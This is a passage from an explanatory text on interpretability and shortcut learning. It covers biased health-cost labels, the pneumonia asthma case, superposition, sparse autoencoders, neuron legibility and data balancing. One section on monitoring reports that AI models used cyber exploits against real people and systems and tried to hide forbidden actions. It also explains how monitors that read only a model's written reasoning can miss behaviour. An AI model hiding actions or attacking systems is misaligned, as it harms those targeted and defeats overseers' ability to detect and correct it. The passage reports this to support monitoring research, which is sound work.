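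Checking the scores against costs would have revealed almost none of this bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Testing in a different health system, which helped in the X-ray case, would not have exposed the bias if that system also used cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

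They then trained new models that differed only in their label. When the label was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. The top group under the chronic-conditions label accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but a larger share of all chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%).

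The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Why deleting race does not delete its influence

None of these models had race as an input. Let a stand for race, x for the other inputs and y for the label. If a model has only x, its best prediction (under squared error) is

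E[y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) · E[y | x, a]

When a model has no access to race, its prediction from x is an average of the predictions that a model with access to race would make, weighted by the probability of each race given x. The prediction still reflects race unless race has no bearing on y once x is known, or x carries no information about race. When the prediction does reflect race, x contains proxies, which are measured variables that stand in for another variable.

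Suppose Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients, and a model is given each patient's health and district but not race. It predicts costs $1,620 below the level for White patients in a district where 90% of patients are Black, and $180 below that level where 10% are. Its predictions for equally sick patients in the two districts therefore differ by $1,440, and White patients in the first district get the lower prediction too. Adding more proxies for race would bring the model's predictions closer to those of a model given each patient's race.

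In the X-ray study, the hospital was not a separate input either, but the images revealed it. Insurance claims could also reveal race, since Black patients had more costs from emergency visits and dialysis and fewer from specialists. Past spending also reflects the disparity directly. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each of these contributed, but all their new models excluded race, so the change in the share of Black patients must have come from the choice of label. They argued that fixing this bias did not require a new fitting procedure, such as adding a fairness term to the loss. They needed to know patients' race for the audit, however, so deleting race from the hospital's records would have concealed the bias without removing it.

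### Asthma patients scored as low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. But another method in the project, which learned if-then rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

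The rule described a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The models' inputs did not include this treatment. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

Intensive care is a hidden intermediate step here rather than a common cause, since asthma led to the care and the care prevented deaths. The same data probably also contain a common cause, which is good health. The 2015 model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement. Doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy, and those patients are also less likely to die. Both patterns depend on how doctors currently treat and test patients, so they may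 no longer hold once a model's output changes those decisions.

Removing the asthma rule would, if anything, have lowered the model's accuracy on an ordinary test, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care.

The researchers rejected the neural networks. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected, but worried about similar patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

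Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They fitted an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, and included ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Anyone could see from the plot that asthma lowered the risk score, and an expert could delete or redraw that term. The plots also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk score. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

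Readers could spot the error in the plots because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Deleting the asthma term is also only a partial fix. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and would change if someone added or removed inputs and retrained the model. If a team removed asthma and retrained, the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease might absorb part of the pattern, just as district can act as a proxy for race.

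Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said that the original model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

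Foundation models are large models that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks, so a single shortcut can spread to many products. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in image models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

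One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on radiology images and captions, to build a COVID-19 classifier from two merged collections of X-rays. One collection contained both COVID-19 and negative cases, and the other contained only negative cases. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified all 45 test images from the all-negative collection but wrongly flagged ten of the 25 negative test images from the mixed one as COVID-19. An attribution method indicated that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 images as similar partly because they had text printed on them.

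Kauffmann and colleagues also tested CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on it fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every picture. The accuracy of classifiers built on two models trained without captions hardly changed. The researchers blame the learning method more than the data, because text in a picture helps to match it to a caption. However, CLIP was trained on different images from the other two models, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text restored the accuracy on pictures with logos to 85.0%.

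The hospital shortcut has reappeared in foundation models for tissue slides. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them and found that their internal values predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models confused one cancer with another, it was often because the slide resembled others from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues standardised the slides' colours and corrected the models' internal values, but performance still dropped between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found no model that was robust throughout.

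Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on sentences in which each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had its usual pattern, but only 40% when the pattern came from another subject area. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual pattern lowered the score only from 94% to 93%.

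This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers deliberately used neutral wording, such as "has a fundamental association with", so the sentence pattern was often the best clue to which fact they wanted. In their most striking example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer to such scrambled prompts only 13% of the time. Results for models without this special training are more relevant, but mixed. When Shaib and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to judge the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy fell from 85% to 48% with unfamiliar sentence patterns, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% either way.

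More recent systems also learn shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six leading models, found that they often answered medical image questions correctly with the image removed, so a high score on such a benchmark does not show that a model can read scans. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that language-model agents learned to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools, so they called those tools unnecessarily.

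### When a readable model reports a biased label

If the health system had replaced its cost algorithm with an additive model that anyone could read, the plots would correctly show that high past spending and certain diagnoses raise the model's score. The model would still underrate Black patients' needs because of label bias, which is a mismatch between the label and the real world.

A doctor would probably not object to these plots, because it seems sensible for higher past spending to indicate greater need. A plot showing that asthma protects pneumonia patients, by contrast, contradicts medical knowledge. To find the bias, someone has to know that the label is cost and compare the scores with another measure of health for each group. Publishing the label and how its designers chose it, as Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose, would help more here than publishing the curves.

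Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs also require a socio-structural explanation, one that refers to the institutions, norms and distribution of resources around a model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to award exactly one A. Mary gets the A because of this limit and because her exam is the best. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam doesn't fully explain her grade, since several students could have done that.

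They apply the same reasoning to the cost algorithm. An attribution method might show that past spending lowered a patient's score, but not why spending was low. They argue that the US health system has long excluded Black patients and underinvested in their care, and that this led to lower scores because the algorithm used cost as the label. They accept that such explanations require sociological expertise and are not useful in every case.

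One objection is that the repair did not depend on this explanation. The manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing the label, and comparing costs with illnesses was enough to identify the label as the problem. The historical explanation is also hard to test. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of doctors and discrimination, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor, which supports one of these reasons but not a complete account. An attribution is easier to test, because one can change the input and measure the output.

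These objections count against using social history to explain one patient's score, but that history can still help in choosing the next label. Recorded chronic conditions depend on diagnosis, so people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses. If unequal access to care caused the bias in cost, it could also bias a label based on diagnoses. Blood tests and other direct measurements would reduce this problem, but only for patients who get tested.

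## Why a neural network's internal parts are hard to read

Doctors could find the asthma error in the additive pneumonia model because each curve belonged to a named input. The hidden values of a neural network have no names, so researchers must work out what each one represents, for example by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. Sometimes this gives a clear answer. But in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

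### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping their activation patterns. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. The standard account comes from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), who studied the effect in toy networks.

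Suppose a layer has only two hidden values, so its activations are a point in a plane, but the network has three features to store. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the layer holds the sum of their directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two hidden values by the two numbers in its direction and adding the results. If the strengths are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the reading for feature 1 is

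r₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. Neither hidden value stands for a single feature. The second one, for example, rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3.

| Active features | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After a cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
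| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU applies this cut-off, which removes all the interference when only one feature is active, because that interference is negative. When two equally strong features are active, the cut-off leaves only those two, at half their strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, the cut-off removes it. Three equally strong features cancel out, so no later layer can distinguish them from an empty input.

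Overlap gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when features are rare and so seldom occur together. If each of the three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that stored two features separately and dropped the third would be wrong about the third in 1% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together in half of all inputs, and overlap would no longer have this advantage.

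A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features can have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but the first hidden value responds equally to both. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. A researcher who knew the two directions could read this layer perfectly, so the difficulty is finding them.

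### Information that is present but unused

Researchers can also look for one property without decoding the whole layer. They train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. In its history of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether activations contained information such as sentence length and grammatical categories. It urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

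The reason for care is that a network may not use information that a probe can find. Suppose a lender's network computes its score from two hidden values as

score = 2h₁ + 0 · h₂

and h₂ happens to track the applicant's age. A probe would recover age perfectly, but no change to h₂ would move the score. Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. It is also why the X-ray researchers, having shown that a network could recognise the hospital, needed a further experiment to find out whether the pneumonia network relied on it.

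Unused information is common because early layers pass on much of the input, whether or not later layers use it. A large probe can also compute a property that the network never computes. For example, an early layer of a language model may contain every word of a sentence, and a large enough probe could learn to identify the grammatical subject from those words.

To test whether the network uses the information in the layer, researchers can change that information and see whether the output changes. Superposition complicates this test too. In the three-feature example, deleting the direction of feature 1 sets the first hidden value to zero. If feature 2 is the only active feature, its reading then falls from 1 to 0.75. The output could change because of this damage to feature 2, even if the network doesn't use feature 1.

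### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as the sum of a few features from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the dictionary so the sum stays close to the original activations, while penalising the use of many features at once. In the example, a dictionary containing d₁, d₂ and d₃ would rewrite the point (0.5, 0.87) as features 1 and 2 at full strength, which the simple cut-off could not do. Researchers then label each feature by examining the inputs that activate it. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

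The penalty can favour a misleading dictionary. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, an extra entry pointing directly at (0.5, 0.87) represents both with one active feature instead of two. The autoencoder then learns a combined feature, although the network stores two separate ones. The Rashomon effect can also arise in the autoencoder, since several dictionaries may fit about equally well, and the random seed can then decide which one training finds. Barez and colleagues list this instability across seeds as a failure mode, along with duplicated features and features that never activate.

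Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether training these autoencoders matters, and found that random baselines matched trained ones on some tests. A good score on such a test can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, because a partly random dictionary would score as well. *Methodological disaster zone* also cites AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Sparse autoencoders can still suggest what a network might represent, but someone has to check each suggestion by changing the network's internal values.

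### Two circuits for the same behaviour

Even a successful intervention may leave more than one possible explanation. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce it. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several incompatible explanations of this kind can fit the same network.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's network flags an application if exactly one of two documents mentions a debt. Let a be 1 if the application form mentions it, and b be 1 if the credit report does. The network has four hidden neurons:

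h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

It computes the score 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃ − h₄ and flags any application that scores above 0.25. The score is 1 when the documents disagree and 0 when they agree.

One researcher deletes h₃ and h₄. The score is now 0.5 when the documents disagree and 0 when they agree, so the network still makes every decision correctly. The researcher concludes that the network works by comparing the documents. Another researcher deletes h₁ and h₂ instead, gets the same scores, and concludes that the network counts mentions of the debt and cancels the result if there are two. The two circuits share no neurons, and each is sufficient but not necessary for the network's decisions.

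The two explanations predict different outputs for unusual inputs. If the lender later enters 0.5 for an unclear document and both documents are unclear, the first circuit gives a score of 0 and the second gives 0.5. The full network also gives 0.5 and flags the application, so the first explanation would be wrong despite passing every earlier test.

A neural network can contain two circuits that are each sufficient to produce the same output. Both are easy to see running in a network of four neurons, but in a large network, a researcher who has found one may have little reason to search for another. Training a network with few connections leaves less room for duplicate circuits, and concept layers assign meanings to some internal values in advance.

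### The case for reading neurons directly

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata holds that neurons are mostly legible and that researchers can study them without first training a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build the case for superposition and previously studied InceptionV1 at OpenAI.

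The essay revisits the original examples. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. Another example was a 2020 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

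A retraining experiment provides stronger evidence. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and then judged 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, neurons in the smaller ones represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than more arbitrary mixtures. This suggests that the architecture caused much of the original difficulty in interpreting the neurons. The experiment is less informative about language models, which have to represent many rare facts and so benefit more from overlap.

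For the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. Unlike the arbitrary groupings that superposition produces, which reveal almost nothing about the network, these groupings can show how the network learned.

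Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B examined neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

These percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must activate to count and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Hindsight is also a risk, since a person looking for a link between two things can usually find one. A description is more convincing if it predicts activations that its writer has not seen.

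Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, or experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

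That test is fairly easy, because even a vague description can rule out most random text. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced them with values that the judge had estimated from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result is evidence that the descriptions are faithful explanations, at least of strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

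They also found that most activations contribute little, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But this is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide a large effect on a rare behaviour, which may be the one a safety researcher cares about.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Within each family of conventional models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if one counts a shared expert that processes every token and that they had left intact.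 These results do not test whether 90% of neurons have one job. They do show that even perfect labels would leave a person with hundreds of thousands of them to combine for a single token. In Lipton's terms, the parts might be transparent while the whole is not.

Other researchers were also sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.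 Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since Hilton's is about how much of a model's workings people understand and Cammarata's is about whether a neuron has a job that someone could name.

Superposition may also occur in one part of a network and not in another. Cammarata's audit covered the neurons inside each layer of a language model. The layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If so, researchers could often read a neuron directly but would still have to disentangle the signals that pass between layers.

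In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to transfer.

### From complete explanations to monitoring

Some of the largest research teams have lowered the priority of explaining whole networks. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it moved towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for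 Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Anthropic's models and others have misbehaved, for example by using cyber exploits against real people and systems and by trying to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey's team therefore wants to develop and use monitors that inspect activations directly.

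Monitoring and investigation require different kinds of evidence. A monitor can be useful if a warning sign is present in the activations, even if nobody knows whether the model uses it. The monitor may still fail in new situations if it has learned a shortcut, such as relying on wording that was common in the test cases. An investigator who wants to know what caused an action needs evidence that the model used the information, which means changing the internal values and checking whether the model still acts the same way.

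## Reducing the data a model learns from

Designers can also change what a model learns from, most simply by giving it less data. If the training data is a table with a row for each example and a column for each input, they can remove columns or rows. Removing columns leaves fewer parts of the model to read and fewer inputs that can substitute for each other. Removing rows does not shrink the model, but it can remove a pattern the model would otherwise learn, or leave few enough examples for a person to look through.

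### Dropping correlated inputs

Because correlated inputs make attributions unstable, analysts often look for them with the variance inflation factor (VIF). To calculate it for one input, they fit a linear regression that predicts this input from all the others. If R² is the share of the input's variance that the regression explains, then

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) of an input is the factor by which its correlation with the other inputs raises the variance of its estimated weight in a linear model. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.98, regressing one on the other gives an R² of 0.96 and a VIF of about 25, so each weight's standard error is five times what it would be without the correlation.

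The variance inflation factor (VIF) can reveal redundancy that pairwise correlations understate. Suppose a lender records salary, bonus, overtime and their total. If the three parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only 0.58 with the total. Together, the three parts predict the total exactly, so its R² is 1 and its VIF is infinite.

The usual procedure is to drop the input with the highest VIF, recalculate, and repeat until every VIF is below a limit, often 5 or 10. These limits are fairly lenient conventions. A correlation of 0.85, as in the credit example of Caraker and colleagues, gives a VIF of only 3.6, so income and the debt-to-income ratio would both stay.

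Dropping one of two correlated inputs makes the weight on the other more certain but changes its meaning. Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. A model that keeps only the first input gives it a weight of 1.98, which reflects the effects of both inputs.

The choice of which input to keep can also be arbitrary, since when there are only two inputs, both have the same VIF. That choice may still affect how well the model performs on new data, as it did for the genetic risk scores that D'Amour and colleagues built. The VIF is calculated without the target, so it can't be used to tell a cause of the outcome from a shortcut.

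Lasso regression selects inputs during fitting by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues state that for two interchangeable inputs with any positive correlation, the ratio of their attributions under the lasso is infinite, so one input receives all the attribution. This seems too strong. With enough data, the lasso gives equal weights to two inputs that matter equally and are not identical, although noise in a small sample can make it drop one.

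### Replacing inputs with principal components

Principal component analysis replaces the inputs with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated with each other. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance (the squares of its weights must add up to 1). Each later component has the largest variance possible while remaining uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two inputs with variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ, the components are

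c₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + ρ

c₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 1 − ρ

At ρ = 0.98, the first component holds 99% of the total variance. Any linear model of the two inputs can be rewritten in terms of the components:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ((w₁ + w₂)/√2) · c₁ + ((w₁ − w₂)/√2) · c₂

The equally accurate models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give c₁ a weight of 1.41. They differ only in their weights on c₂, which are 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Discarding c₂ therefore removes the whole difference between them, and retraining with another seed will not reintroduce it.

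The drawback is that the attributions no longer refer to things people recognise. The sum of two similar measurements may still have a sensible name, such as "size", but a component of 30 tumour measurements generally mixes all 30. A lender cannot usefully tell an applicant that the fourth component was too low. Translating the model back into the original inputs does not recover the lost information. In the example, keeping only c₁ amounts to choosing the weights (1, 1), so the equal split of credit comes from the method, not from evidence about the two inputs.

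Discarding the components with the least variance can also discard the signal, because the analysis does not use the target. If the outcome depends on the difference between two nearly equal measurements, c₂ contains all the information needed to predict the outcome, even though it has only 1% of the variance.

### Balancing groups of examples

Removing examples addresses a different problem. For example, a dataset might contain 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, with 95% of the photographs showing the usual background.

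| Group | All photographs | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 25 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 25 |
| Correct if the model uses only the background | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 100 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 950 photographs correctly and the other 50 incorrectly. Its average accuracy is 95%, higher than that of a rule that recognised the bird itself 90% of the time in every group. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the bird rule.

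Cutting each group to 25 photographs leaves 100 in which the background does not predict the label, so training no longer rewards a model for using it. An inspector can confirm this from the counts without examining the model, but only for the background. If most of the waterbird photographs came from one camera, a model could still learn to identify waterbirds by signs of that camera.

Balancing also removes 900 examples, which makes accidental patterns more likely. An irrelevant yes-or-no detail, such as whether there is a cloud in the top left corner, has about a 3% chance of matching the label in at least 60 of 100 photographs. Among 1,000 such details, about 28 would match that often by chance. With 1,000 photographs, a detail would almost never match the label in at least 60% of them by chance.

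### Simple balancing against more complex methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested balancing on four benchmarks. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The other three involved recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and detecting toxic comments.

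They balanced groups either by removing examples or by reweighting, which keeps every example but draws those from small groups more often. They compared both with two more complex methods. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

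| Method | Group labels in training | Birds | Hair | Sentences | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Balancing by reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Balancing by removal | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

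Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence task. On the other three benchmarks, balancing by removal averages 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO. In the sentence task, the shortcut is that words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, but only about 7% of the training examples contain such a word. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 examples, which is a large loss of data to remove a pattern that affects so few.

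For the birds, the smallest group has 56 pictures, so balancing the groups leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. A network can do well with so few partly because it has already learned from the large ImageNet collection, and a network without that earlier training would probably need more.

Reweighting keeps all the data but is more fragile than removing some of it. A large network can classify most pictures by their background and memorise the rare exceptions, even when the exceptions are drawn more often. When Idrissi and colleagues took away the usual safeguards against memorising, such as stopping training early, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 with removal.

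Every method in the table also needed group labels on a separate validation set, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for balancing by removal and by about 15 to 20 points for the other methods. Someone has to suspect the shortcut before labelling the groups, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals but not with the inverted colours.

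Without group labels, researchers can try to guess the groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, alters every training picture in a fixed way after training and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The model applies one shared rule to pictures that fit the shortcut, so its predictions for them tend to stay the same, but it has learned the exceptions one by one, and those predictions flip more easily. Rebalancing with the guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true labels.

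Baseline scores differ greatly between papers. Ordinary training scored 57.3% on Waterbirds for Kumar and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it with group labels. That gap is as large as the gain from balancing with the true labels in Kumar's experiment, so a method's improvement means little unless we know how carefully the baseline was tuned.

### Pruning the examples that teach a shortcut

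Balancing removes examples from a group at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a network may learn a shortcut mostly from a small share of the examples. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network tended to misclassify women with glasses. Removing just the 10% of the men with glasses whose faces were hardest to classify greatly reduced these errors, while removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help.

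Mulchandani and Kim isolated the cause in a second experiment. They drew a line through 100 training pictures of one kind of object, 2% of that class, and later tested the network on pictures of another kind of object with the same line. The network assigned almost all the test pictures to the wrong class when the 100 training pictures were the hardest in their class, but made almost none of these errors when they were the easiest. A likely reason is that a clear picture already has a low loss, which the line can't reduce much further, while in an unclear picture the line is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

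This suggests removing the hardest examples in each class, which requires no group labels. The method works only if the shortcut is weak. In Waterbirds the shortcut is so strong that pictures with the usual background become easy, and the hardest pictures are the exceptions most needed for training. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there and removed only pictures with the usual background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also made the two classes equal in size, so some of the gain may come from that.

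In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which 40% of the Waterbirds pictures to keep. Worst-group accuracy was 58.2% for a random choice, 74.6% for the hardest pictures, 30.2% for the easiest, and 83.3% when the groups were balanced as far as their sizes allowed. The two papers seem to recommend opposite approaches because the shortcuts they studied differ in strength. Hard examples are worth keeping if they contradict the shortcut and worth removing if they contain it, but someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell which case applies.

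Balancing beat random choice on seven of the ten benchmarks that Dharmasiri and colleagues tested and did worse on three, including the sentence and comment tasks. With very small selections, results also depended on which pictures represented each group. Choosing the hardest pictures from each group worked no better than choosing randomly within each group, and sometimes worked worse, perhaps because hard examples include mislabelled ones.

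A difficulty score cannot separate a mislabelled scan from a correctly labelled scan of a rare disease, so pruning by difficulty may delete both. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning methods, which mostly aim to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers. *Better than Balancing* takes a more direct approach, estimating which training examples contribute most to a shortcut and removing them.

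Data has to be pruned before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a shortcut and trained them for another 70 passes through the data without the examples that taught it. The networks still relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

### Summarising a dataset with prototypes

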